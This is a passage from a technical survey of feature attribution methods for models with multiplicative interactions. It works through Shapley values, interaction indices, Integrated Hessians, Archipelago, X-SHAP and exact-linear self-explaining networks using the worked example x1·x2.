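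The monomial's features are interchangeable and its total error is convex in the scores, so some optimal list gives every feature the same score. For even d, a score of 2/d is optimal, and the minimum total error is one less than the number of ways to choose d/2 of the d features. That number almost doubles with each added feature, which confirms the conjecture for the monomial.

| Features | Binomial, insertion, list of zeros: total | Mean per subset | Monomial, deletion, best list: total | Mean per subset |
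|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8 | 0.125 | 19 | 0.30 |
| 12 | 32 | 0.008 | 923 | 0.23 |
| 18 | 128 | 0.0005 | 48,619 | 0.19 |

Both averages fall, the first quickly and the second roughly in proportion to 1/√d. The total grows mainly because there are more subsets, so its growth is weak evidence that explanations get worse as products get longer.

The average error can also fall without the explanations getting better, because an average over all subsets gives little weight to the changes people are most likely to ask about. A random subset contains about half the features and rarely includes every feature in a product, so a list of zeros is right for almost every subset and still misses the entire output of 2 when all features are present. The best scores for the monomial have a similar defect. With 20 features, each score is 0.1, which correctly predicts a fall of 1 when ten features are removed.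 But removing a single feature also lowers the output by 1, and the explanation predicts a fall of only 0.1.

The conclusion about what these networks can model is also too strong. You and colleagues' definition allows the weight of each term to depend on the whole input, so a per-feature network can give the term x1 the weight x2 and compute the product exactly. The bounds apply because the test holds the contributions fixed while features are added or removed, so they limit the change claim and not the accuracy of the network. You and colleagues also describe the features as correlated, but the theorems don't involve a data distribution, so in the terms used here the features interact.

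They also show that assigning contributions to groups of features removes the error. For x1·x2, a single contribution of 1 for the pair is enough. Like the product, it appears only after both features are inserted and disappears when either is deleted. In general, a polynomial whose terms involve m different sets of features needs at most m groups to reach zero insertion and deletion error. This relies on zero as the reference value. If the features start at (1,1) and move to (3,2), inserting x1 alone raises the product from 1 to 3, which a single contribution for the pair cannot account for.

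You and colleagues use the theorem to motivate a method for building such networks, also called Sum-of-Parts. One attention module selects groups of image patches or words, a frozen pretrained model makes a prediction from each group with everything else blanked out, and a second module computes a weighted sum of these predictions. In their experiments on images and text, Sum-of-Parts had the lowest errors among networks of this kind. The sum accurately describes the new network at the level of groups, but it doesn't explain what the pretrained model does with the features inside a group.

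### Attributions that are no better than guessing

People often want an explanation to answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a higher income would raise an applicant's score. *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that attributions can fail to improve on random guessing for such questions. The theorems cover every method that is complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP. They assume the model could be any member of a moderately rich class, a condition neural networks easily meet.

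A rule that turns attributions into yes-or-no answers about models has two success rates, one for models where the true answer is yes and one for models where it is no. Guessing by coin flip gives ½ for each, and always answering yes gives 1 and 0, so the two rates sum to 1 in both cases. In the worst case, no rule based on complete and linear attributions has a higher sum.

Additive explanations can fail as thoroughly on an additive model as on a product, so multiplication is not the reason they err. Suppose a model has one feature z, which equals 3, and the reference point is 0. The functions 2z and 4z − 6·ReLU(z − 2) both equal 0 at the reference point and 6 at the input, so completeness requires an attribution of 6 for both. But at z = 3 the first function has slope 2 and the second has slope −2. Anyone who uses only the attribution to judge whether the function is rising or falling must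 give the same answer for both, and so will be wrong about one. Bilodeau and colleagues also use additive functions as their counterexamples.

You and colleagues say their own theorems need only a simple polynomial, while those of Bilodeau and colleagues need highly nonlinear models. The example above needs only one kink, so the contrast is smaller than they suggest. The more important difference is that You and colleagues ask how well any fixed list can predict many changes to one known function, while Bilodeau and colleagues ask what a reader can infer from the list when the function is unknown.

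Despite these theorems, there are still several ways to learn about a model's behaviour. Bilodeau and colleagues show that the gradient, which is not complete, can be used to answer questions about the model's behaviour sufficiently close to the input. A reader may also know more about the model than the theorems assume. If the reader knows that the model is c·x1·x2 with an unknown constant c, attributions of (3,3) at (3,2) with reference point (0,0) establish that c = 1, which determines every prediction. Finally, once someone has defined a task precisely, evaluating the model repeatedly can work better than many complex attribution methods. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* considers three such tasks: describing behaviour near an input, finding features on which a model should not rely, and advising people how to obtain a different decision.

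*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) has a similar name but concerns features that are correlated in the data. It gives a machine-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when the features are collinear, meaning they carry nearly the same information. This result implies nothing about features that a model multiplies.

### Shapley residuals

The bounds above establish that an additive explanation loses something. Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues (2021), in *Shapley Residuals*, measure how much it loses for a given model and input. They place each subset of features at a corner of a cube and draw an edge between any two subsets that differ by one feature. For two features, the cube is a square with four edges. They assign each edge the change in output from inserting that feature. In an additive model, inserting x1 changes the output by the same amount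 whichever other features are present.

For each feature, the method then proceeds in three steps:

1. Record the changes on the edges that insert this feature, and put 0 on all other edges.
2. Assign a value to each corner so that the differences along the edges match this record as closely as possible, in the sense of least squares.
3. Subtract these differences from the record. What is left over is the feature's Shapley residual.

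The corner values also yield the Shapley value, as the rise from the empty set to the full set.

For x1·x2 at (1,1) with reference point (0,0), inserting x1 changes the output by 0 if x2 is absent and by 1 if x2 is present. The best corner values are 0 for the empty set, ¼ for x1 alone, −¼ for x2 alone and ½ for both. This last value is x1's Shapley value, as before. The residual is ¼ or −¼ on each of the four edges, so its length is ½, compared with 1 for the record of changes. With two features, the residual's length is always half the absolute value of the mixed difference between the reference point and the input.

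With more features, residuals also help to locate the interaction. In the previous section's example, x1 + 2·x2·x3 at (1,1,1), every feature had an attribution of 1. The residual of x1 is zero, but those of x2 and x3 are not. Kumar and colleagues also define residuals for sets of features, and the residual for x2 and x3 together is zero, so x2 and x3 interact only with each other. The additive function x1 + x2 + x3 has the same attributions, but all its residuals are zero.

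An invented admissions model shows how such a warning could help. The model computes g + d − 2·g·d, where g is −1 for men and 1 for everyone else, and d is 1 or −1 for the two departments. It admits applicants whose result is positive. An applicant with g = 1 and d = 1 gets 0 and is refused, while a man applying to the same department gets 2 and is admitted. If both features average 0, the refused applicant's SHAP values are both 0, through the kind of cancellation described in the previous section. The residuals are not zero, so they would warn an auditor that the zero SHAP values do not mean gender is irrelevant.

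Kumar and colleagues found the same cancellation in a decision tree that uses the light level and the hour to predict whether an office is occupied. At a light level of 320 and the hour 10, the tree gives a probability of 0.01. Learning the light level first raises the average prediction from 0.24 to 0.40, but learning it after the hour lowers the prediction from 0.25 to 0.01. The Shapley value of light is the average of these two changes, +0.16 and −0.24, which is only −0.04 even though light matters in both orders. The residual of light has a length of 0.20, five times the size of its Shapley value.

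A residual of zero is weaker evidence than a large one. If the features are independent and x1 equals its mean, the product's residuals are zero, because inserting x1 changes nothing, with or without x2. Correlation can cause the opposite error. If SHAP fills in missing features with values that are likely given the known ones, an additive model with correlated features has nonzero residuals. For x1 + 3·x2 at (1,1), they grow in proportion to the correlation. Diagnosing interactions in the model requires the version of SHAP that draws missing features independently of the known ones.

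The exact calculation requires evaluating every subset of features, which limits it to about 20 to 30 features in practice. Kumar and colleagues present residuals as a warning to attach to Shapley values, not as explanations themselves, and they leave open whether residuals would help people make better decisions.

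## Explanations that include a term for the pair

A single term for the pair explains x1·x2 without error only if both features have a reference value of zero. For other reference values, the explanation also needs terms for the individual features.

### The four parts of a product

Write each feature as its mean plus a deviation, x1 = m1 + (x1 − m1) and x2 = m2 + (x2 − m2), and multiply out:

x1·x2 = m1·m2 + m2·(x1 − m1) + m1·(x2 − m2) + (x1 − m1)·(x2 − m2).

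If the features are independent, the first part is the average output, and knowing x1 changes that average to m2·x1. The second part is this change, which x1 makes on its own. The third part is the same for x2. The last part, the pair term, belongs to both features jointly and equals the mixed difference between the means and the input. At (3,2), the four parts are as follows.

| Means | Constant | x1 | x2 | Pair | Sum |
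|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| (1,1) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| (4,1) | 4 | −1 | 4 | −1 | 6 |
| (3,2) | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

The sum is exact in every row, but the size of the pair term depends on the reference point. It falls from 6 to 2 to 0 as the means move from (0,0) to (1,1) to (3,2). A pair term of zero is not evidence that the model treats the features separately, because the features may just be at their means. Dividing the pair term by both features' deviations from their means removes this dependence. The result is 1, the coefficient of the product, in the first three rows and undefined in the last.

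SHAP values mix these parts. Hiabu and colleagues proved that if the method draws missing features independently of the known ones, a feature's SHAP value is its own term plus half of each pair term it belongs to, a third of each triple term, and so on. With means (4,1) this gives −1 − ½ = −1.5 for x1 and 4 − ½ = 3.5 for x2, as calculated earlier. Listing the parts separately shows that the SHAP value of zero in their example, x1 + x2 + 2·x1·x2, is the sum of 0.4 from the feature's own term and −0.4 from its half of the pair term.

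The pair term also distinguishes the product from the additive function x1²/3 + 3x2²/4, which the earlier methods could not do at (3,2). With (0,0) as the reference point, the additive function's parts are 3 for x1, 3 for x2 and 0 for the pair, while the product's are 0, 0 and 6.

With four numbers, a reader can predict the output when any feature switches between its reference value and its input value. With means (1,1), for example, returning x1 to 1 removes its own term and the pair term. This leaves the reference output plus the term for x2, 1 + 1 = 2, which is the true output at (1,2). The four numbers are not enough to predict the output at other values, such as x1 = 4, or to identify the operation. For example, with reference point (0,0), the unit ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) and the product have the same parts at (1,1): 0, 0 and 1. A reader given the parts as functions, with a line for each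 feature and a surface for the pair, can predict the output everywhere.

### Correlated features

The split is an instance of functional ANOVA, a statistical technique for writing a function as a constant plus terms for single features, pairs and larger groups. To compute the terms, one must choose values for the absent features. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (2024) distinguishes three versions. The baseline version sets absent features to a fixed reference point. The marginal version draws them from the data without regard to the known features, and the conditional version draws values that are likely given the known ones.

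For independent features, the marginal and conditional versions agree, and on the product they both match the baseline version with the means as reference point. Correlation separates them. Suppose both features are normally distributed with mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5. The parts of the product at (3,2) are then:

| Version | Constant | x1 | x2 | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (0,0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
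| Marginal | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 6.5 |
| Conditional | 0.5 | 4 | 1.5 | 0 |

All three rows sum to 6, but the conditional version has no pair term at this input. If x1 is 3, the expected value of x2 is 1.5 and the expected product is 4.5, so the explanation attributes much of the product's effect to x1. The conditional version makes the opposite error for the additive function x1 + x2, assigning it a pair term of −2.5. This second error also affects Shapley residuals.

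### Indices that stop at pairs

*Distributing Synergy Functions* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) proves that once the reference point is fixed, four mild requirements determine the complete split for methods that assign a number to every group of features. The numbers must sum to the change in output, and a group containing a feature without any effect must get zero. A group must also get zero if its features have no effect while all other features stay at the reference point. Finally, adding a function in which a group gets zero must leave that group's number unchanged. Only one method satisfies all four requirements, and for the product it gives the pair (x1 − r1)·(x2 − r2), where (r1, r2) is the reference point.

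A complete split of a model's output has one part for each subset of its d features, or 2^d parts, so practical methods usually stop at pairs and must decide where to count the larger interactions. The Shapley interaction index, which Grabisch and Roubens generalised to groups of any size in 1999, averages the mixed difference of a pair over the possible sets of other features already present. For x1·x2 at (3,2) with reference point (0,0), there are no other features, so the index is the mixed difference itself, 6. But the Shapley values of the single features are 3 and 3, so adding all three numbers gives 12, twice the model's output of 6.

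Three later indices avoid this double counting:

- The n-Shapley values of Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, also known as k-SII, keep the Shapley interaction index for pairs and subtract half of each pair term from the Shapley value of each of its features. The single terms of the product become 3 − 3 = 0.
- The Shapley–Taylor index, by Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, gives each feature the change it causes when it is the first to leave the reference point. It inserts the features in random order and gives each pair the average mixed difference, computed with the features that precede both.
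- *Faith-Shap* (2022) treats the problem as a regression. It chooses the single and pair terms whose sums best match the model's outputs on all subsets of features, and requires an exact match when no features or all features are present.

For the product, all three indices give single terms of 0 and 0 and a pair term of 6 with reference point (0,0), and 2, 1 and 2 with reference point (1,1). This agreement follows from a general theorem by Bordt and von Luxburg. If a model is a sum of functions of at most n features each, all three indices of order n recover such a sum exactly, provided that absent features take values independently of the known ones or that the features themselves are independent. For n = 1, this means that SHAP values are faithful to models without interactions, however nonlinear the effect of each feature is. For n = 2, the theorem covers the product and any sum of pairwise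 products. The recovered terms depend on the chosen reference and may differ from the formula that a developer wrote. With the means (1,1) as reference, the single terms 2 and 1 appear although the formula x1·x2 has only one term.

The indices differ when the model contains interactions among more features than the explanation allows. The table shows each index's terms for a product of four features, all equal to 1, with zero as the reference point. The columns on the right compare the resulting predictions with the true output when only some features are present.

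| Index | Each feature | Each pair | 1 present | 2 present | 3 present | 4 present |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-SII | −0.25 | 0.33 | −0.25 | −0.17 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Shapley–Taylor | 0 | 0.17 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Faith-Shap | −0.20 | 0.30 | −0.20 | −0.10 | 0.30 | 1 |
| True output | | | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Dhamdhere and colleagues require that a pure interaction contribute nothing to terms below the highest order, so the Shapley–Taylor index assigns zero to the single features. *Faith-Shap* argues that this favours the highest-order terms, because the lower ones then depend only on what happens at the reference point. In this example, Faith-Shap is closer to the model's output when two or three features are present, but it predicts a fall when one feature is added alone, which leaves the output unchanged. Neither method's pair terms describe anything in the model, which contains no pairwise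 products.

Pair terms can also be zero when pairs do interact. Dhamdhere and colleagues consider a majority vote of three features, which returns 1 when at least two are present. The mixed difference of any two features is 1 if the third is absent and −1 if it is present, so the Shapley interaction index, which averages these differences, is 0. At order 2, both k-SII and Faith-Shap assign ⅓ to each feature and 0 to each pair, while the Shapley–Taylor index assigns ⅓ to each pair and 0 to each feature. The theorem does not apply here because the vote also contains a three-way interaction.

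### Integrated Hessians

Integrated gradients also extends to pairs of features. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2021), in *Explaining Explanations*, observed that a feature's attribution is itself a function of the input, so one can apply integrated gradients to it again. They call the method Integrated Hessians, after the matrix of second derivatives.

With reference point (0,0), the first application to the product gives each feature x1·x2/2. The second splits each half equally between the features, which gives four quarters. At (3,2), each quarter is 1.5. Two of the quarters involve both features, so the pair receives 3 and each single feature receives 1.5.

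These numbers are guaranteed to sum to the change in output, and each feature's row always sums to its integrated gradients attribution, which here is 3. In an additive model the pair terms are zero, so each feature's single term equals its whole attribution. But Janizek and colleagues interpret the single term as the feature's main effect after subtracting its interactions, and this is wrong for the product. Moving x1 from 0 to 3 while x2 stays at 0 doesn't change the output, so the effect of x1 on its own is 0, not 1.5. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes Integrated Hessians as the continuous analogue of the Shapley–Taylor index, but that index assigns all 6 to the pair.

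Lundstrom and Razaviyayn use the function x1·x2 to criticise the method and propose a correction. Their version first assigns the exact single and pair parts of the split, then applies Integrated Hessians only to interactions of three or more features. For the product, this gives each single feature 0 and the pair 6. Applying integrated gradients more times, as Butler and colleagues do to obtain attributions for triples, also reduces the error. Each further application halves the single features' shares, so a third leaves them 0.75 each and raises the pair's share to 4.5.

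The gradient carries information that the Shapley-based indices ignore. For x1^100·x2, with both features starting at 0 and ending at 2, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn note that integrated gradients assigns 100/101 of the output to x1, while Shapley values divide it equally. However, a gradient-based term for the pair needs second derivatives, which are zero almost everywhere in ReLU networks. One must replace each ReLU with a smooth approximation, so the explanation describes a slightly different network.

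### Archipelago

The pair term is the joint effect minus the sum of the separate effects, and its sign may confuse people. Suppose a model scores the sentiment of a review, and "bad" and "awful" each lower the score by 1 on their own but by only 1.5 together. The pair term is −1.5 − (−2) = 0.5, which is positive even though both words are negative. Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020), in *How does this interaction affect me?*, argue that such a number is suitable for detecting interactions but not for attributing the output. Their framework, Archipelago, separates the two tasks.

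For attribution, it moves a group of features from the reference point to their actual values, leaves the other features at the reference point, and reports the change in output. The two words together get −1.5. For the product at (3,2), the pair gets 6 with reference point (0,0), and 6 − 1 = 5 with reference point (1,1), where the pair term was 2. Janizek and colleagues point out that this measures the group's total contribution, not its interaction. With reference point (0,0), the additive function x1²/3 + 3x2²/4 also gives the pair 6.

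Tsang and colleagues justify the group total with an axiom they call set attribution. If a function is a sum of parts that use separate groups of features, each group should receive the value of its part. In x1·x2 + x3, the pair should receive x1·x2 and the third feature should receive x3. Archipelago satisfies this axiom if every part is zero at the reference point. At the reference point (1,1,1), both parts equal 1, so at (3,2,4) the pair receives 5 instead of 6 and the third feature receives 3 instead of 4. The Shapley–Taylor index and Integrated Hessians do not satisfy the axiom in general, because both divide a group's contribution among smaller terms.

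The detection step decides which features belong together. It computes the mixed difference for each pair, divides it by the distance of each feature from its reference value, and squares the result. For x1·x2 this score is 1 for every reference point that differs from the input in both features, so it does not shrink as the pair term does. If there are other features, Archipelago computes the score once with all of them at their actual values and once with all of them at the reference point, and averages the two. Squaring prevents opposite signs from cancelling, so every pair in the majority vote, where the Shapley interaction index was misleading, gets a score of 1. But both measurements can miss an interaction that appears only when some of the other features are present and others absent, and the method assumes that such cases do not occur.

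Archipelago merges overlapping pairs, so it explains x1·x2 + x2·x3 with one group of three features and one number. The explanation stays short and its sum is correct, but it no longer shows that x1 and x3 do not interact.

### Explanations in product form

An explanation can also be a product, rather than a sum with extra terms. In *X-SHAP*, Bouneder, Léo and Lachapelle (2020) explain an output as a base value multiplied by one factor per feature. They had in mind fields such as insurance, where actuaries already use models in which each characteristic of a customer multiplies the price. The factors are the exponentials of the Shapley values of the output's logarithm. Since the logarithm of a product of two features is additive, two numbers describe it completely.

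At (3,2) with reference point (1,1), the base value is 1 and the factors are 3 and 2. With reference point (4,1), the base value is 4 and the factors are ¾ and 2. The factor for x1 depends only on the reference value of x1, whereas the SHAP value of x1 depends on the reference values of both features. If the reference is a data set, geometric means replace ordinary means. A reader can use the explanation to predict the effect of returning either feature or both to the reference point, and a reader who knows that the model is a product can extend it to any positive values.

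Bouneder and colleagues prove that only one set of factors reproduces the model's output and also meets the condition that removing either of two features changes the other's factor by the same ratio. In their tests on house prices, diabetes and car insurance, the factors multiplied to the prediction almost exactly. The method guarantees this match, so it does not show that the models themselves multiply features.

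The method requires strictly positive outputs. If x1 or its reference value is 0, the logarithm is undefined, and a single zero in the data makes a geometric mean zero. For negative values, one could explain the size of the product through log|x1| + log|x2| and treat its sign separately. But the sign of x1·x2 is the product of the two signs, so it still involves an interaction between the features.

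Sums are difficult for an explanation that multiplies one factor per feature. For x1 + x2 at (3,2) with reference point (1,1), the base value is 2 and the factors are about 1.83 and 1.37. Their product is 5, the correct output. But if x1 returns to 1, the explanation gives 5/1.83 = 2.74, while the true output is 3. An additive explanation would be exact here. A model such as x1·x2 + x3 mixes the two operations, so neither a sum with one number per feature nor a product with one factor per feature can describe it.

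### The cost of additional terms

With 100 features, an explanation that includes all pairs has 100 single terms and 4,950 pair terms. Including larger groups soon becomes impractical. Even a product of ten features with nonzero means splits into 1,024 parts, although ten factors describe it exactly. Bordt and von Luxburg found very high degrees of interaction in their tests of nearest-neighbour classifiers, which predict from the most similar training examples, but note that one can explain a prediction by showing those examples. A model that needs a long list of terms may therefore be easy to understand through a different form of explanation.

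Pair terms also take a lot of computation, because the exact Shapley-based indices require the model's output for every subset of features. Dhamdhere and colleagues reduced the work in their language experiments by computing pair terms only among the words with the largest attributions. On one film review, a negation produced a pair term equal to 78% of the total change in the score. Selecting words by attribution can miss interactions, though, because a feature's own effect may cancel its share of an interaction and leave it with a small attribution.

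Some models allow exact calculation. Hiabu and colleagues use the fact that a shallow decision tree involves only a few features. If one tree uses two features and another uses three others, decomposing each tree separately requires 10 averages, whereas treating the model as a function of five features requires 31. A general network with many inputs doesn't allow this saving.

Sampling also adds errors. Bordt and von Luxburg tested this on checkerboard functions of 3 and 7 features, each a single interaction among all its features. With too few samples, the estimates contained single-feature and pair effects that the functions do not have. These false effects disappeared with enough samples for the 3-feature function. For the 7-feature function, the estimates reliably detected the interaction but did not measure it precisely, even with up to a million samples.

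### Smallest sufficient sets

Interactions also increase the computation needed to find the smallest set of features that guarantees a prediction when held fixed. Suppose a classifier approves an application when x1·x2 is at least 3, and at (3,2) each feature may vary by up to 1. If both vary, the product can fall to 2. Holding x1 at 3 keeps the product at 3 or more, and holding x2 at 2 keeps it at 4 or more. Either feature alone is therefore a smallest sufficient set, but this correct guarantee does not show that the classifier multiplies the features.

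Refaeli and colleagues proved that with interactions of some constant order, finding such a set is Σ₂ᵖ-hard. Problems in the class Σ₂ᵖ involve deciding whether some choice works against every possible response. Here the choice is a set of features, and it works if it preserves the prediction however the other features vary. Under standard assumptions, the worst case requires exponentially many formal checks, compared with a linear number for an additive network, and each check is a hard problem. The theorem doesn't specify the order at which finding the set becomes hard, so it does not by itself establish that the problem is hard for networks with only pair terms.

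Their algorithms remain practical under either of two conditions. The first is a stricter definition of a sufficient set, which evaluates each term of the network at its own worst values for the free features. Suppose x2 is free and appears in two terms, which equal −2 and 3 when x2 = 0, and 3 and −2 when x2 = 1. The output is 1 in both cases, so the prediction is safe. The stricter definition evaluates the first term at x2 = 0 and the second at x2 = 1, which gives −4 and rejects the set. Any set that passes is also sufficient under the original definition, but a smaller sufficient set may exist. In exchange, the algorithm can bound each term separately and add up the worst losses.

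The second condition is that interactions are sparse. The algorithm puts features that interact, directly or through other features, in the same group, much as Archipelago does. If every group is small, the algorithm can treat each as one unit and find a smallest sufficient set under the original definition.

On nine data sets, Refaeli and colleagues compared both approaches with two greedy methods, which remove features one at a time. All the networks had explicit terms for single features and pairs. With sparse interactions, the new algorithm found the smallest sets of features on average on all nine data sets and was fastest on seven. On average, its sets for the German Credit data contained 31% of the features and took 216 seconds to find, compared with 55% and 1,620 seconds for the better greedy method. The stricter definition produced the smallest sets on only four data sets, though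 it was faster than both greedy methods on eight.

The sparse method becomes harder to use as interactions include more features. On bicycle rental data, allowing interactions of up to four features instead of two increased accuracy from 91.6% to 93.0%. The algorithm solved every case for interactions of two and three features, but had much more difficulty finishing at four because the merged groups were larger.

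## Linear explanations that reproduce the output exactly

Pair terms make an explanation longer, whereas a per-input linear explanation keeps to one coefficient per feature. Several methods make such an explanation exact. They build the model, or rewrite an existing one, in the form

f(x) = w(x)·x = w1(x)·x1 + … + wd(x)·xd,

so that at every input the coefficients times the features add up to the output without error. The developers of such methods often present this exactness as a guarantee of faithfulness.

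### Many coefficients for one product

The product x1·x2 has this form with the coefficients (x2, 0), because x2·x1 + 0·x2 is the product. The coefficients (0, x1) work equally well, and so does any mixture (c·x2, (1 − c)·x1), where c can be any number and can vary with the input. If each feature's credit is its coefficient times its value, x1 gets a share c of the output and x2 gets the rest. At (3,2), c = 1 gives credits of 6 and 0, c = ½ gives 3 and 3, and c = 2 gives 12 and −6.

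Functions without products also have this freedom, because adding any vector v with v·x = 0 to w leaves the sum unchanged. At (3, 2), one such vector is (2, −3). The additive function x1 + x2 has the natural coefficients (1, 1), but adding this vector gives (3, −2), which also produces the correct output of 5. With d features, the coefficients can move in d − 1 independent directions.

There is even a recipe that works for every model and every nonzero input:

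w(x) = f(x)·x / ‖x‖²,

where ‖x‖ is the length of x. For the product at (3,2) this gives (18/13, 12/13), or about (1.38, 0.92). The recipe needs only the input and the output, so anyone can apply it to a model about which they know nothing else.

The choice of coefficients matters when a reader uses them to predict a change in the output. In the table, each set of coefficients stays fixed while one feature increases by 1.

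| Coefficients at (3,2) | Credit | Output at (3,2) | Prediction at (4,2) | Prediction at (3,3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 6 and 0 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| (0, 3) | 0 and 6 | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| (1, 1.5) | 3 and 3 | 6 | 7 | 7.5 |
| (1.38, 0.92) | 4.15 and 1.85 | 6 | 7.38 | 6.92 |
| True product | | 6 | 8 | 9 |

No row predicts both changes. The reason is that a feature can affect the output through the coefficients as well as through its own term. The slope for feature j is

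∂f/∂xj = wj + Σi xi·∂wi/∂xj.

With the coefficients (x2, 0), the term for x2 is always zero. The feature x2 affects the output only through the coefficient of x1, with a slope of 3 at this input, so an explanation that lists only the current coefficients omits this effect.

### Coefficients and slopes

In a linear model, the coefficients reproduce the output and are also the slopes. For the product, no choice of w(x) can do both. Suppose w(x) is the gradient at every input, so that f(x) = ∇f(x)·x. Multiply the whole input by a positive number t and follow the output as t grows:

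d/dt f(tx) = ∇f(tx)·x = f(tx)/t.

Only multiples of t satisfy this equation, so f(tx) = t·f(x). Doubling all the features must therefore double the output, but doubling two features quadruples their product.

If multiplying a function's input by t multiplies its output by t^k, the function has degree k, and by Euler's theorem ∇f(x)·x = k·f(x). The product has degree 2, which is why gradient times input gave 12 instead of 6 at (3,2).

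The theorem exposes a conflict in an influential early design. *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (Alvarez Melis and Jaakkola, 2018) starts from linear classifiers and generalises them in stages, aiming to make explanations explicit, faithful and stable. One part of the network turns the input into concepts, another computes a relevance for each concept, and an aggregator combines the two, in the simplest case by multiplying each concept by its relevance and adding the results. During training, a robustness loss penalises the distance between the network's gradient and the gradient it would have if the relevances stayed constant.

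If the concepts are the raw features, this loss is zero everywhere only when the relevances equal the gradient. The network is then homogeneous of degree 1, so it cannot compute a product. For the product x1·x2 at (3, 2), the gradient is (2, 3), and the closest relevances that reproduce the output are about (0.62, 2.08), at a distance of 1.66. The smallest possible distance at any point x is |x1·x2|/‖x‖, which is zero only when one of the features is zero. A network trained with this loss therefore either incurs some penalty or computes the product inexactly.

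Learned concepts avoid the conflict. If the network forms the single concept x1·x2, a constant relevance of 1 gives the correct output and the correct slopes. The multiplication then happens in the part of the network that forms the concepts, and the sum does not describe that part.

ReLU networks without biases, the constants that layers normally add, automatically have degree 1. Doubling the input doubles the value of every unit without switching any on or off. The gradient of such a network, multiplied by the input, therefore reproduces its output exactly. Mohan and colleagues used this property in 2019 to interpret image-denoising networks as linear filters that adapt to each image, as Golden (2025) recounts in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*. Arcadia Science has applied equivalent linear maps to models of gene expression and of how genotype relates to phenotype.

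The coefficients of a bias-free ReLU network also predict how the output changes when one or more features change, as long as no unit switches on or off. Such a network can still contain interactions. For example, x1 − ReLU(x1 − x2) equals the smaller of the two features, which matches their product when both are 0 or 1. But doubling the inputs to a bias-free network doubles its output, so a network that outputs 6 at (3,2) must output 12 at (6,4), where the product is 24. The network therefore needs biases to approximate a product over a whole region.

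Biases bring in an intercept that depends on the input, and this resolves the conflict for any smooth function:

f(x) = w(x)·x + w0(x), with w(x) = ∇f(x) and w0(x) = f(x) − ∇f(x)·x.

For the product at (3,2), this gives the function 2x1 + 3x2 − 6 from the earlier comparison. The credits of the two features sum to 12, and the remaining −6 is credited to neither. The intercept, w0(x) = −x1·x2, now contains the interaction. With an intercept, any coefficients, even all zeros, can reproduce the output if the intercept makes up the difference.

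### How training decides the credit

When a network computes its own coefficients, many sets of coefficients can give the same output, so training has to determine which set the network returns. *Interpretable Mesomorphic Neural Networks For Tabular Data* (Kadra, Pineda Arango and Grabocka, 2023) uses a hypernetwork, a network whose outputs serve as the weights of another model. The hypernetwork takes the input and returns an intercept and a coefficient for each feature, and a linear model with these weights makes the prediction. The training loss combines the prediction error with a penalty on the absolute values of the weights.

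The hypernetwork can be any deep network, so the final linear form does not limit what the whole model can represent. For example, the hypernetwork could return zeros as coefficients and the complete product as the intercept. Among exact solutions, the loss favours the one with the smallest penalty, and in Kadra and colleagues' formulation the penalty includes the intercept. At (3,2), that solution has a coefficient of 2 for x1 and zeros elsewhere, because the feature with the larger value needs the smaller coefficient. All the credit therefore goes to x1, whereas at (2,3) it all goes to x2. At (0.5, 0.5), the solution with the smallest penalty puts the whole output into the intercept. A trained network may not reach these extremes, but no term in the loss favours equal credit or correct slopes.

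Kadra and colleagues define a feature's contribution as its coefficient times its value, and justify this as the change in the prediction when the feature is set to zero. But their formula keeps the coefficients fixed, whereas the network would recompute them for the new input. With the coefficients (2, 0), the formula gives x2 a contribution of 0, although setting x2 to zero reduces the product from 6 to 0.

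One of their experiments tests how well fixed coefficients work on other inputs. The task was to separate two classes of points that form interlocking half-moons, and the network classified every point correctly. The linear model that the network generated for a single point correctly classified 84% of the ten nearest examples from each class, and 77% of the nearest 200. The coefficients therefore apply to nearby points to some extent, but they are clearly less accurate there than the network that produced them.

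They also compared the network with eight other sources of attributions on three synthetic data sets. One measure was the correlation between the attributions and the effects of removing features. On this measure, the mesomorphic network scored 0.99 on linear data but only 0.62 on nonlinear data, where a sampling version of SHAP scored 0.97. The mesomorphic network had the lowest infidelity on all three data sets, tying with several methods on the linear one. However, most of the other methods explained a conventional network instead, so the mesomorphic network's low infidelity may partly reflect that it is easier to approximate with a linear function.

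Across 35 classification data sets, the accuracy of the mesomorphic network did not differ significantly from that of a conventional network with the same architecture. On three of those data sets, it produced explanations 1,710 to 11,400 times faster than SHAP did for the conventional network.

*Neural Additive Experts* (Xiong, Sinha and Zhang, 2026) allows each feature's contribution to be nonlinear. Each feature has several experts, which are small networks that receive only that feature. A gate that receives all the features sets the experts' weights, and the feature's contribution is the weighted average of its experts' outputs. The prediction is the sum of the contributions plus a constant. Xiong and colleagues proved that, with enough experts, this design can approximate any sum of continuous functions of single features and pairs of features as closely as desired.

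The proof assigns each product entirely to one feature's contribution. Suppose x2 lies between −4 and 4, and x1 has two experts that output 5·x1 and −5·x1. The gate gives them weights of ½ + x2/10 and ½ − x2/10. At (3,2), the experts output 15 and −15 with weights 0.7 and 0.3, so x1 contributes 10.5 − 4.5 = 6, the entire product, and x2 contributes zero. Swapping the features' roles gives x2 all the credit without changing the predictions.

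Here too, a penalty influences the division, this time on the variance among the outputs of each feature's experts. If each feature contributes half of the product, its experts need to be only half as far apart, which cuts their variance to a quarter. If the two features have the same distribution, the total penalty is then half that of the one-sided solution. This penalty therefore pulls the credits at (3,2) towards 3 and 3, while the penalty in mesomorphic networks pulls them towards 6 and 0. Both networks can compute the same product, so the difference in credit comes from the training method.

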